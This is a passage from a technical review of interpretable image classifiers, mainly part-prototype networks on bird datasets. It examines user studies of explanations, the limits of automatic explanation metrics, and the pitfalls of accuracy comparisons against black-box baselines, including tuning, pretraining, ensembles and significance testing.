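| Study | Explanation | Overall accuracy | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
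|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 65.5% | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| 2022 | CHM-Corr with boxes | 69.7% | 86.0% | 53.5% |
| 2023 | Five images of one species | 54.6% | 91.0% | 22.3% |
| 2023 | One image each of five species | 64.6% | 79.8% | 49.3% |

In both studies, the better explanation made people more sceptical. They caught more mistakes but also doubted more correct predictions.

### How often the classifier is wrong

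That trade-off looks favourable partly because both studies used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. The classifier in the 2023 study is right on 88.6 per cent of CUB's test images. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates on those images, those who saw five species would be right about 76 per cent of the time, and those who saw only the predicted species about 83 per cent. Someone who accepted every prediction would be right 88.6 per cent of the time. The five-species display improves overall accuracy only if the classifier is wrong more than about 29 per cent of the time.

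The projection is rough because people might become less suspicious if they knew that mistakes were rare. Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. A conservation worker who would rather check ten correct identifications than miss one false record could still prefer the display that makes people more sceptical.

One way to use people's scepticism better is to let the classifier label the images it is confident about and pass only the rest to people. The 2022 study estimated how such teams would perform. On CUB, adding people raised CHM-Corr's accuracy from 85.5 to 86.3 per cent. The standard classifier, whose users saw no explanation, reached 87.4 per cent alone and 87.5 with people. CHM-Corr's explanations helped individuals most, but its team was less accurate because its classifier was weaker.

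### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

The 2021 study found little correlation between how well a heatmap fits the object and how accurately people perform with it, which suggests that localisation scores are a poor measure of usefulness. It used 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset and measured localisation with the pointing game and two measures of overlap with the bounding box. On dogs, the correlations with human accuracy were negligible. The highest correlation on either dataset was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between localisation and participants' confidence.

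Localisation could still matter despite these results. In the 2021 study, only about two people judged each image with a given explanation, so the accuracy figures for single images are very noisy, and noise weakens a measured correlation. The test also excluded the classifier's mistakes, where a good explanation would matter most. Still, one would expect a weak relationship on fine-grained data, because an explanation can easily score well against a box around the whole animal.

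Faithfulness scores also had no clear link to people's ability to predict a model's output in earlier work by Colin and colleagues, as described in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). On some datasets, people did worse with the more faithful explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven automatic metrics for counterfactual explanations with human ratings. The correlations changed in size and even direction between datasets, and no combination of metrics reliably predicted the ratings.

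Heatmaps from existing methods usually differ in sharpness and complexity as well as faithfulness, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues varied only the faithfulness. They generated curves in which a short peak or valley determined the class, told 200 people that an AI had classified the curves, and highlighted the peak or valley. For some groups, they shifted the highlight so that it covered only part of the peak or valley. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new curves.

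| Overlap between highlight and decisive stretch | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answers predicted correctly | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The drop from full overlap to 70 per cent is large, about 0.76 standard deviations, but the difference between 100 and 85 per cent is inconclusive. Large differences in faithfulness therefore matter to people, but the small ones that often separate leading methods may not. These results may not apply to photographs. Baer and colleagues chose curves because participants had no prior knowledge to fall back on, whereas someone looking at a bird can often ignore a bad heatmap.

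### What each kind of test misses

People cannot see whether an explanation is faithful, and *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that they may trust a heatmap simply because it highlights the object. Davoodi and colleagues build this preference into their score by instructing participants to reject a prototype that shows tree bark, for example, even if the classifier relies on the bark.

*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) used mock-up heatmaps, concepts and prototypes for CUB photographs instead of a model's real explanations, which let the researchers control what each participant saw. This is a sensible way to compare formats, but people's reactions to a mock-up don't measure how faithful an explanation is to a model. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds.

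Asking people whether they understood an explanation is an unreliable way to check that they did. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the explanations tracked performance only when the highlights were fully correct. Even then, only 14 of 51 participants could name the pattern that decided the class. HIVE's participants rated their understanding lower after they learned their scores, but they still wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

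Automatic metrics have the opposite limitation, because they don't take the user into account. A deletion score is the same whether the user is an ornithologist or a novice, and a consistency score does not change if the display contains too many prototypes to read. ProtoTree's 511 nodes became apparent as a problem only when Kim and colleagues tested the tree with people. In a separate exercise, participants correctly answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple decision tree, so they understood how such trees work, but they could not reliably use ProtoTree's explanations to tell its right predictions from its wrong ones.

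## Comparing accuracy on the standard datasets

If an interpretable classifier is as accurate as a black box, a developer has little reason to choose the black box. Huang and colleagues describe part-prototype networks as comparable in accuracy to non-interpretable models. Their 2023 benchmark on CUB includes a baseline with the same backbone and an ordinary final layer, so it can be used to check this claim. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each model classified correctly.

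| Model | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 82.3 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| ProtoTree | 70.1 | 71.2 | 68.7 | 73.2 | 72.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| ProtoPool | 80.3 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 81.1 | 82.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| TesNet | 82.8 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 84.6 |
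| Huang and colleagues' model | **84.0** | **85.1** | **82.5** | **85.4** | **86.5** |

On ResNet-34, ProtoPNet is 3.1 points less accurate than the baseline, and TesNet is 0.5 points more accurate. On VGG-19, ProtoPNet beats the baseline by 2.9 points and TesNet beats it by 6.3. ProtoPNet's accuracy hardly differs between the two backbones (79.2 on ResNet-34 and 78.0 on VGG-19). It beats the baseline on VGG-19 because the baseline is 7.2 points less accurate there than on ResNet-34.

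### Why a black box can lose to its interpretable version

Anyone can use a part-prototype network as a black box by ignoring its prototypes, so the best possible black box is at least as accurate as the best interpretable model. If a black-box baseline is less accurate than a part-prototype network, either the baseline was poorly tuned or the prototype layer improves accuracy in a way that could also be built into a black box.

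The 2023 results show signs of poor tuning. The ResNet-152 baseline is less accurate than the much smaller ResNet-34 baseline. Fairly routine changes to ProtoPNet's similarity function and training also raised its accuracy by 2.6 to 5.8 points, depending on the backbone. On ResNet-34, it gained 3.1 points and exactly matched the baseline. Huang and colleagues call the baseline the simplest non-interpretable model and don't report making similar changes to it.

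A much larger comparison from 2026 has the same problem. Carretero and colleagues trained nine backbones on five datasets, once with an ordinary final layer and once with OPAL, using three random seeds. OPAL matched or beat the ordinary layer's accuracy in 39 of the 45 cases, with an average gain of 2.9 percentage points. The gain averaged 7.6 points on cars and 4.5 on birds, but only about 1 on pets and dogs and 0.4 on flowers. It was largest, at 12.4 points, for ResNet-50 on cars, where the ordinary layer reached only 71.9 per cent.

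Some of these baselines are clearly too weak. The ResNet-152 baseline scored 76.0 per cent on CUB, compared with 81.5 in 2023. OPAL scored 80.7 per cent with that backbone, which is above the weaker baseline but below the 2023 figure. ConvNeXt-Base has three times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-Tiny, yet its baseline was less accurate on cars (82.1 against 87.8 per cent). In a further test on ImageNet, the ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline scored 76.7 per cent. The pretrained weights came from the software library torchvision, which gives their accuracy on ImageNet as 82.5 per cent, so the retraining seems to have made the network worse. Every model was trained with the same learning rate and for 30 passes through the training set, and these settings may not suit every model.

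The study also includes a better control, a version of OPAL without the single-location rule and the competition between prototypes, which are the only parts that localise its explanations. This version keeps the fixed directions for each species and averages over the whole image, as many black boxes do.

| Model, with ConvNeXt-Tiny | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
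| Ordinary final layer | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| Fixed directions only | 85.0 | **90.6** | 92.6 | 85.8 | **96.3** |
| Full OPAL | **85.6** | 90.3 | **92.8** | **86.9** | 96.1 |

OPAL is on average 1.6 points more accurate than the ordinary classifier, but just 0.3 points more accurate than the version that uses only fixed directions. Most of the advantage therefore comes from a different way of scoring classes, which a black box could also use. The result supports the claim that OPAL's localised explanations reduce accuracy little, if at all, but gives little reason to think they improve it.

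Part of the benefit may come from how the fixed directions affect training. A species' score is the negative distance between two vectors of length 1, and ranges from about −1.41 to 0. With 200 species, the softmax of these scores cannot give any species a probability above about 2 per cent. The training loss therefore stays high even for photographs that the model classifies correctly, which may help to prevent overfitting.

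### Backbone and pretraining

Published accuracies often come from backbones with different pretraining. Some are pretrained on ImageNet, which contains general photographs, and others on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of wildlife and plants, including many birds. A backbone pretrained on iNaturalist has learned to tell bird species apart before training on CUB begins.

The table compares ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet with ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, using the figures of Huang and colleagues.

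| Model | ResNet-152, ImageNet | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 71.2 | 82.2 | 11.0 |
| ProtoPool | 81.5 | 85.5 | 4.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 82.0 | 85.6 | 3.6 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 85.1 | 87.1 | 2.0 |

The architectures also differ, but the smaller network is more accurate in every comparison, so pretraining probably explains most of the gain. The iNaturalist backbone has no black-box baseline, and comparing ProtoPool's 85.5 per cent with the ResNet-34 baseline's 82.3 per cent would credit its prototypes with the benefit of pretraining on more bird images.

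OPAL's main comparison mixes backbones in this way. Carretero and colleagues use ConvNeXt-Tiny for OPAL and its baseline but take some rival results from earlier publications. The 79.2 per cent listed for ProtoPNet matches its 2023 figure for ResNet-34. The 82.2 per cent for ProtoTree and 85.5 per cent for ProtoPool match their figures for ResNet-50 with iNaturalist pretraining. If those are the sources, the comparison overstates OPAL's lead over ProtoPNet and understates its lead over ProtoPool.

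### Cropping and augmentation

Cropping makes the task easier. If a bird's bounding box is half as wide and half as high as the photograph, cropping to the box and enlarging the result gives the bird four times as many pixels. An eye ring that covers 25 pixels in the cropped image would cover about 6 in the full one. Cropping also removes most of the background, and it requires a bounding box, which a birdwatcher's own photograph doesn't have. Carretero and colleagues crop the birds and dogs but not the cars, pets or flowers. Comparisons within each dataset are fair as long as every model gets the same images, but accuracy on cropped birds should not be compared with accuracy on whole photographs.

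ProtoPNet's usual recipe augments the training set with rotated, skewed and sheared copies of each image, which expands CUB's 5,994 training photographs about thirtyfold, to about 180,000. OPAL's protocol holds back a fifth of the training photographs for validation and makes 30 passes (epochs) through the rest, altering the images at random. Those 30 passes cover about 144,000 images, fewer than a single pass through ProtoPNet's expanded set. The same number of epochs can therefore mean very different amounts of training in different papers.

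Even a simple augmentation can change a comparison. Sacha and colleagues used random masking, which raised ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB from 76.4 to 78.6 per cent and TesNet's from 81.6 to 82.6. ProtoPool gained only 0.1 points, and ProtoPNet gained nothing on Stanford Cars. A black box could be trained on the same masked images, so a prototype model trained with this augmentation should be compared with a baseline that also uses it.

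### Ensembles

An ensemble adds up the class scores of several separately trained models. The table gives Huang and colleagues' results on CUB, all from models pretrained on iNaturalist.

| Model | One model | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 87.1 | 88.3 | 88.5 |

An ensemble of three ProtoTrees is more accurate than a single ProtoPool, although a single ProtoTree is 3.3 points less accurate. Black boxes can also be combined into ensembles, so a fair comparison sets five prototype models against five black boxes. Ensembles also give the user much more to read, because each member adds its own prototypes. Five models with ten prototypes for each of 200 species contain 10,000 prototypes.

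### The same model in different papers

Reported accuracy for the same model can also differ when the stated backbone is the same. For ProtoPNet on ResNet-34, Huang and colleagues report 79.2 per cent, and Sacha and colleagues report 76.4, averaged over three runs. Hoffmann and colleagues' ProtoPNet reached 79.6 per cent on that backbone before their attacks. The 3.2-point gap between the lowest and highest figures is larger than the 3.1 points by which ProtoPNet trails the 2023 baseline. Huang's and Sacha's figures are closer for TesNet (82.8 and 81.6) and ProtoPool (80.3 and 80.8).

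ProtoTree scores 70.1 per cent in the first benchmark, where it is the least accurate prototype model, and 82.5 per cent in the second, where it is the most accurate. Sacha and colleagues state that they used ResNet-34 with ImageNet pretraining, but 82.5 is very close to the 82.2 that Huang and colleagues report for ResNet-50 with iNaturalist pretraining. The backbones may therefore not match, in which case the gap is weak evidence about replication. If they do match, two groups used the same design and got results 12.4 points apart.

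An interpretable model can also be badly tuned. In OPAL's comparison, ProtoTree scores 17.5 per cent on flowers, compared with 95.6 per cent for the black box. Carretero and colleagues note that others have also found that ProtoTree performs poorly on that dataset. The 78-point gap is probably due to failed training rather than an inability of prototype decision trees to recognise flowers.

### How large a difference has to be

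CUB has 5,794 test photographs, so one percentage point is about 58 of them. If a model classifies 80 per cent correctly and the photographs count as a random sample, the 95 per cent interval around its accuracy is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{5794}}\approx\pm0.010$$

or about one point in each direction. Two models tested on separate samples of this size would have to differ by about 1.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

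Since researchers test both models on the same photographs, they can use a more sensitive, paired test. It ignores every photograph that both models get right or both get wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. McNemar's test, in its simplest form, calculates

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

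TesNet's 0.5-point lead over the ResNet-34 baseline amounts to about 29 photographs. If exactly one of the two models is right on 579 photographs, a tenth of the test set, then $b$ is 304, $c$ is 275 and $z$ is 1.2, which is not significant. If exactly one is right on only 174 photographs, the same lead gives a $z$ of 2.2, which is significant. We cannot tell which case applies from the two accuracies alone. The table shows how closely two models would have to agree for some reported gains to be significant.

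| Gain on CUB | Points | Photographs | Significant only if the models differ on fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPAL over ProtoPool | 0.1 | 6 | 0.2% of photographs |
| Zhu and colleagues' model over TesNet | 0.16 | 9 | 0.4% |
| TesNet over the ResNet-34 baseline | 0.5 | 29 | 4% |
| Huang and colleagues' model over the ResNet-34 baseline | 1.7 | 98 | 44% |

The first two gains are almost certainly too small to mean anything, since accuracy varies by more than that between runs of the same design. Combining three ProtoTrees raised accuracy by 4.4 points, so the ensemble must correct at least 255 of a single tree's mistakes. The last gain would be significant for almost any pair of models this accurate, but doubts about the baseline's tuning remain.

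The spread over random seeds understates the uncertainty in a reported accuracy. Carretero and colleagues give OPAL's accuracy on CUB as 85.6 ± 0.2, where 0.2 is the standard deviation over three training runs. All three runs use the same test photographs, so the 0.2 doesn't include the uncertainty from which photographs happened to be in the test set, which is about ±0.9 points at this accuracy.

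The 0.16-point lead over TesNet means little, because Zhu and colleagues' own accuracy figures for their full model differ by 0.20 points. They report 90.82 per cent in the main comparison and 91.02 per cent in the ablation study, with the same consistency and stability scores in both.

### Wrong labels and familiar photographs

Van Horn and colleagues asked bird experts to check CUB in 2015 and found that at least 4 per cent of its class labels were wrong. If the test photographs have the same error rate, about 230 of them are labelled with the wrong species, and a perfect classifier would score only 96 per cent. A model at 90.8 per cent makes about 530 apparent mistakes, but a good share of these may be correct answers. Random label errors affect all models in much the same way, but systematic ones may not. If annotators confused the same two sparrows in the training and test photographs,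 a model that learned to confuse them in the same way would score higher.

The pretraining data can also include test photographs. According to CUB's download page, its images overlap with ImageNet's and may overlap with the training data of any network pretrained on images from Flickr. The problem is more serious for Stanford Dogs, because Khosla and colleagues took its photographs from ImageNet, which has categories for the same breeds. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have been trained on test photographs labelled with their breeds.

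This overlap inflates the accuracy of both black boxes and prototype models, but it can still distort the comparison between them. If the backbone already separates the breeds, the choice of final layer makes little difference to accuracy. That may be one reason why OPAL's average gain was 1.1 points on dogs and 7.6 on cars. A model that keeps its backbone frozen could also benefit more from the overlap than one whose later training overwrites what the backbone learned.

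### When the backbone decides the result

With the newest backbones, accuracy depends less on the choice of prototype model. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues trained six prototype models on three vision transformer backbones. DINO was pretrained on ImageNet and DINOv2 on a much larger dataset, and ViT-S is a smaller network than ViT-B. The table gives their accuracy on CUB with five prototypes per species.

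| Model | DINO, ViT-B | DINOv2, ViT-S | DINOv2, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 78.9 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 81.7 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
| ProtoPool | 78.2 | 87.4 | 89.9 |
| TesNet | 82.3 | **89.0** | 90.4 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 84.5 | 88.2 | 90.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | **86.9** | 88.2 | **90.8** |

With the strongest backbone, the six designs differ in accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Replacing DINO with DINOv2 at the same network size improves each design by 3.9 to 11.7 points. ProtoPNet, the oldest design, reaches 88.2 per cent on DINOv2, higher than any single model in the 2023 benchmark. When a 2026 paper compares a new design on DINOv2 with an old one on ResNet, the difference in accuracy therefore comes mostly from the backbone.

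These features still need some training on birds to reach such results. When Zhu and colleagues kept the backbone frozen and used their prototypes directly, accuracy was 78.0 per cent. Training one added transformer block raised it to about 91 per cent. The older designs had three added blocks to train, because they performed best with three. This helps prevent under-tuning of the older designs, but it means the models had different numbers of trainable parameters.

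The study has no ordinary linear classifier on the same features, so it doesn't show how much less accurate prototypes are than a black box. The closest evidence comes from its concept bottleneck models on DINOv2 ViT-B. A plain one was 90.1 per cent accurate, but its attributes pointed to the right body part only 15.6 per cent of the time. One built on Zhu and colleagues' prototypes raised that figure to 47.0 per cent, but its accuracy was 1.9 points lower, at 88.2 per cent. Some of the plain model's extra accuracy may come from leakage, so a more faithful explanation could require giving up some of it.

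Freezing the backbone gives a cleaner comparison of classifiers. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) does this for endoscopy images, using the same features from a frozen transformer for three standard classifiers and an interpretable one based on prototypes and if-then rules. It leaves out prototype networks that train their own backbone, because including them would mix the quality of the features with the effect of adapting them.

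With a backbone pretrained on endoscopy images, the rules came within a few points of a linear classifier and a support vector machine on AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates normal from abnormal images. The gap was wider with ImageNet pretraining, so the loss in AUC from using interpretable rules depended on the features. A simple, readable classifier needs features that already separate the classes, while a more flexible one can partly compensate for poor features. If the same holds for birds, the accuracy gap between interpretable models and other models would be smaller with iNaturalist or DINOv2 pretraining than with ImageNet pretraining.

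### Whether consistency and accuracy rise together

Huang and colleagues argue that interpretability and accuracy do not conflict, because models with higher consistency scores, meaning more prototypes that keep to one body part, also tend to be more accurate. Their benchmark supports the correlation. The six prototype models rank in the same order by consistency as by accuracy on four of the five backbones, and in a similar order on VGG-19.

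They also propose a mechanism, in which a model whose prototypes shift between body parts compares the head in one photograph with the stomach in another and so makes mistakes. Within ProtoPNet, species with more consistent prototypes have higher accuracy, and consistency rises during training. Both results seem to fit this mechanism.

Other explanations fit these results equally well. A distinctive species that always sits in the same pose is easier to classify, and its prototypes are also more likely to match the same body part. Training improves many properties of a network at once, whether or not one causes another. Selection may also contribute, since researchers rarely publish a new design that is much less accurate than existing ones. Designs with consistent prototypes but poor accuracy would then be missing from any table of published models.

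Changes to a single design are more informative, and in several of them the two scores come apart:

| Design | Change | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet-152 with ImageNet to ResNet-50 with iNaturalist | 16.4 → 16.4 | 71.2 → 82.2 |
| ProtoTree | One model to five | 16.4 → 16.8 | 82.2 → 87.2 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | ResNet-152 with ImageNet to ResNet-50 with iNaturalist | 62.1 → 56.9 | 85.1 → 87.1 |
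| Zhu and colleagues' model | Training the backbone without the loss that ties patches to prototypes | 63.7 → 55.6 | 78.0 → 90.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | Adding that loss | 55.6 → 66.4 | 90.8 → 91.0 |

Accuracy can rise by 5 to 13 points while consistency stays the same or falls, and consistency can rise by 11 points while accuracy barely changes. ProtoPNet on DINOv2 is the most extreme case, with high accuracy but almost no consistent prototypes. The head-and-stomach mechanism can't apply in general, because a strong backbone can provide enough information to identify the species from almost any location in the image.

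The correlation also does not hold among three newer models that use ConvNeXt-Tiny. LucidPPN has the highest consistency but the lowest accuracy, at 81.5 per cent, compared with 85.6 for OPAL, 84.3 for PIP-Net and 84.2 for the black box. LucidPPN's separation of colour from shape may reduce its accuracy, though its training also differs in other ways.

To find out how much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable, researchers have to impose an interpretability requirement on a fixed model and measure the change in its accuracy. Even a perfect correlation between consistency and accuracy among prototype models would not measure this loss, because a black box has no prototypes and so no consistency score. Accuracy could rise with consistency across all the interpretable models while every one of them remained less accurate than a well-tuned black box.

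Sacha and colleagues did this with their alignment loss, which discourages prototypes from responding to pixels outside the displayed patch. The table gives accuracy on unaltered CUB photographs as the weight of that loss increases. All the models were trained on masked images.

| Model | Weight 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | **78.6** | 78.1 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
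| TesNet, ResNet-34 | **82.6** | 82.4 | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.3 |
| ProtoPool, ResNet-34 | 80.9 | 80.4 | **81.5** | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-34 | **82.9** | 81.9 | **82.9** | 81.7 | 72.4 |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-16 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 74.6 | **75.1** | 74.8 |

On CUB, the effect of interpretability on accuracy depends on the model and the backbone. ProtoPNet lost 2.1 points on ResNet-34 but gained 1.6 on VGG-16. On ResNet-34 its displayed boxes became better aligned, with their average shift (PLC) falling from 16.7 to 8.5 per cent. TesNet lost 3.3 points and its boxes were no better aligned. ProtoTree's accuracy held up until the highest weight, where it collapsed. A study that tests one weight on one backbone could therefore find that accuracy falls, rises or stays the same.

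### Designing a fair comparison

These problems suggest a procedure that a single laboratory could carry out:

1. Choose at least two backbones, fix their pretrained weights, and check the pretraining images for copies of the test photographs.
2. Use the same cropping and augmentation for every model, and count training in images seen instead of epochs.
3. Give every model, including the black box, the same number of tuning trials, and judge the trials on photographs held back from the training set.
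4. Include two black-box controls, an ordinary classifier and the prototype model with its interpretability constraints removed.
5. Run the comparison once with frozen backbones and once with trainable ones.
6. Train each model with several seeds, and compare ensembles only with ensembles of the same size.
7. Publish which test photographs each run classified correctly, so that others can carry out paired tests.

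Comparing an interpretable model with an ordinary classifier shows whether a developer would lose accuracy by switching to it. Comparing it with an unconstrained version of itself shows whether the constraints reduce accuracy. OPAL's average lead fell from 1.6 points to 0.3 in this second comparison. Freezing the backbone isolates the effect of the final classifier, but training it is closer to how developers use these models.

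A claim that two models are equally accurate needs a stated margin, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. Suppose a black box and a prototype model have the same accuracy on CUB, and that on 10 per cent of the test photographs one is right and the other wrong. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in accuracy is then about ±0.8 percentage points, before any allowance for variation between seeds. That would rule out a one-point loss of accuracy from using the prototype model, but not a half-point loss. Researchers would need about 15,400 test photographs to rule out a half-point loss under the same assumptions, which is more than CUB contains in its training and test sets combined.

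## Whether explanation scores can rank interpretable models against black boxes

Explanation scores, unlike accuracy, often can't be compared across all classifiers. Huang and colleagues include a black-box baseline alongside the prototype models in their benchmark, but list its consistency and stability as "N/A". Both scores start from a prototype's activation map, and an ordinary classifier has no prototypes.

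FunnyBirds avoids this problem by converting every explanation into an importance score for each body part, but this method works only for rendered birds. For photographs, researchers can either use a metric that applies to both kinds of model, such as the deletion score, or derive prototypes from the black box.

### Why deletion scores don't transfer between models

A deletion score needs only a heatmap and a predicted probability, so it works for any classifier. However, the score depends on how quickly the probability falls when pixels are removed, which varies between classifiers even when their heatmaps are equally good.

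Suppose a classifier of 200 species gives the red-bellied woodpecker a raw score of 10 and every other species 0. As the evaluator removes the image a quarter at a time, starting with the pixels the heatmap ranks as most important, the woodpecker's score falls to 6, 3, 1 and 0. The softmax turns the five scores into probabilities of 0.99, 0.67, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.005, which gives a deletion score of 0.32. If a developer divides all the classifier's raw scores by 2, the classifier still names the same species for every photograph, and the heatmap ranks the pixels in the same order. But the probability starts at 0.43, and the deletion score improves to 0.08.

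Real models differ in this way too. OPAL's scoring rule cannot give any of 200 species a probability above about 2 per cent, so a deletion score based on those probabilities would be below 0.02 for any heatmap, even a random one.

### An audit of industrial inspection models

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) compared deletion scores across four classifiers, using industrial images rather than bird photographs. Their main dataset consists of 64-by-64-pixel maps of silicon wafers that show which chips failed. The classifiers sort the maps into eight defect patterns and a ninth class for wafers without a pattern. The table gives averages over three training runs. Macro-F1 measures classification quality, giving every class equal weight.

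| Classifier | Explanation | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | **0.853** | 0.525 | 0.511 |
| ResNet18 with attention | Grad-CAM | 0.849 | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.792 | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention rollout | 0.747 | **0.211** | **0.693** |

Ranking the models by deletion score gives the exact reverse of their ranking by macro-F1. A reader who used the deletion score to compare models would conclude that the worst classifier is the easiest to explain.

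Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to the explanation methods. The same classifier, ViT-Tiny, scored 0.211 with attention rollout and 0.492 with Grad-CAM. With RISE, all four classifiers scored between 0.091 and 0.130. Removing pixels in random order gave scores between 0.480 and 0.508 for the three classifiers with a reported baseline, so those three were about equally sensitive to masking. The Grad-CAM maps for ResNet18 and DenseNet121 did no better than a random order. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps can be coarse. Swin-Tiny's map, for example, comes from a grid of 2 by 2 locations, whereas ViT-Tiny divides the wafer into 16 by 16 patches.

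The ranking also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. When these pixels were blurred instead of set to zero, ResNet18 had the best score (0.559) and ViT-Tiny fell to third (0.693).

A second dataset, of industrial product photographs, gives better evidence that the classifier itself affects the score. The same four architectures, each trained once, classified the products as good or defective. With RISE explaining all four, deletion scores ranged from 0.656 for ViT-Tiny to 0.938 for DenseNet121. If DenseNet121's average confidence never rose as pixels were removed, a score of 0.938 means that it was still at least 0.87 with half the image blacked out. The test used only defective products, and a large black area may itself look like a defect, in which case even a perfect heatmap would get a poor score.

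Comparing each heatmap with a random order on the same classifier removes some of this effect. On the wafers, attention rollout scored 0.26 better than the random order and ResNet18's Grad-CAM scored 0.01 better, while DenseNet121's Grad-CAM scored 0.04 worse. A comparison of ProtoPNet with a black box needs the same random-order baseline, and ideally one explanation method that works for both.

### Deriving prototypes from a trained classifier

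Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, take the other approach and derive prototypes from a black box. An ordinary classifier has one weight vector $v$ for each species. It multiplies $v$ with the feature vector $z_j$ at each of the $N$ locations of the feature grid and averages the results. If $v$ is the sum of $k$ smaller vectors, the score splits into $k$ parts:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j\cdot v=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j\cdot \tilde p_i\Big),\qquad v=\tilde p_1+\dots+\tilde p_k$$

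Each $\tilde p_i$ serves as a prototype with its own heatmap and its own contribution to the score. The contributions add up to the original score, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same. Tan and colleagues find the prototypes in three steps:

1. Collect the feature vectors from the training photographs of one species, and approximate each as a sum of $k$ shared vectors $p_i$. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows only positive numbers, so the shared vectors can add to one another but not cancel out. They therefore tend to correspond to parts, such as the head, belly and wing when $k$ is 3.
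2. Multiply each shared vector by a number $\alpha_i$, chosen so that the sum comes as close as possible to $v$.
3. Divide the remainder, $v-\sum_i\alpha_i p_i$, among the prototypes. Choose the shares $r_i$ so that the heatmap of each share resembles the heatmap of the prototype it joins. The final prototype is $\tilde p_i=\alpha_i p_i+r_i$.

The table compares the results on CUB, in per cent, with two models that learned their prototypes during training.

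| Score and model | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: TesNet | 53.3 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| Consistency: Huang and colleagues' model | **70.6** | **62.1** | **56.5** | **68.1** | **72.0** |
| Consistency: post-hoc prototypes | 62.3 | 60.0 | 49.7 | 65.2 | 60.0 |
| Stability: TesNet | 65.4 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Stability: Huang and colleagues' model | 72.1 | 70.8 | **63.5** | 67.6 | 71.8 |
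| Stability: post-hoc prototypes | **79.5** | **76.0** | 56.9 | **82.8** | **80.7** |

Tan and colleagues conclude that their post-hoc prototypes are better than those of earlier part-prototype networks. They compare them only with a basic version of Huang and colleagues' model, without its two main improvements, and call this the fair comparison. The full model's prototypes are more consistent on all five backbones, but the post-hoc prototypes are more stable on four. Tan and colleagues used three prototypes per species, compared with ten for Huang and colleagues.

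### Whether built-in prototypes explain better

These results weaken the claim that a classifier needs built-in prototypes to have good ones. The post-hoc prototypes are 1.6 to 4.1 times as consistent as ProtoPNet's, even though the underlying classifiers weren't trained to be interpretable. ProtoPNet's low scores therefore can't be due to the backbones alone. However, Huang and colleagues' full model has the highest consistency, by 2 to 12 points, so training for interpretability can still help.

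The classifiers are also a stronger black-box baseline for accuracy. Tan and colleagues trained them with a simple recipe, using horizontal flipping as the only augmentation. The classifiers match the 2023 baseline on ResNet-34 and beat it by 3.6 to 6.1 points on the other four backbones. Huang and colleagues' model led the 2023 baseline by 1.7 to 7.4 points. If both groups prepared the photographs in the same way, its lead over these classifiers is at most 1.7 points, and on ResNet-152 it trails them by 1.1.

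High consistency does not show that the classifier recognises a woodpecker by its head, belly and wing, because $v$ can be split in infinitely many ways that give the same predictions. For example, three copies of $v/3$ would reproduce every prediction, with three identical heatmaps. The method chooses among these splits by how much their heatmaps look like parts.

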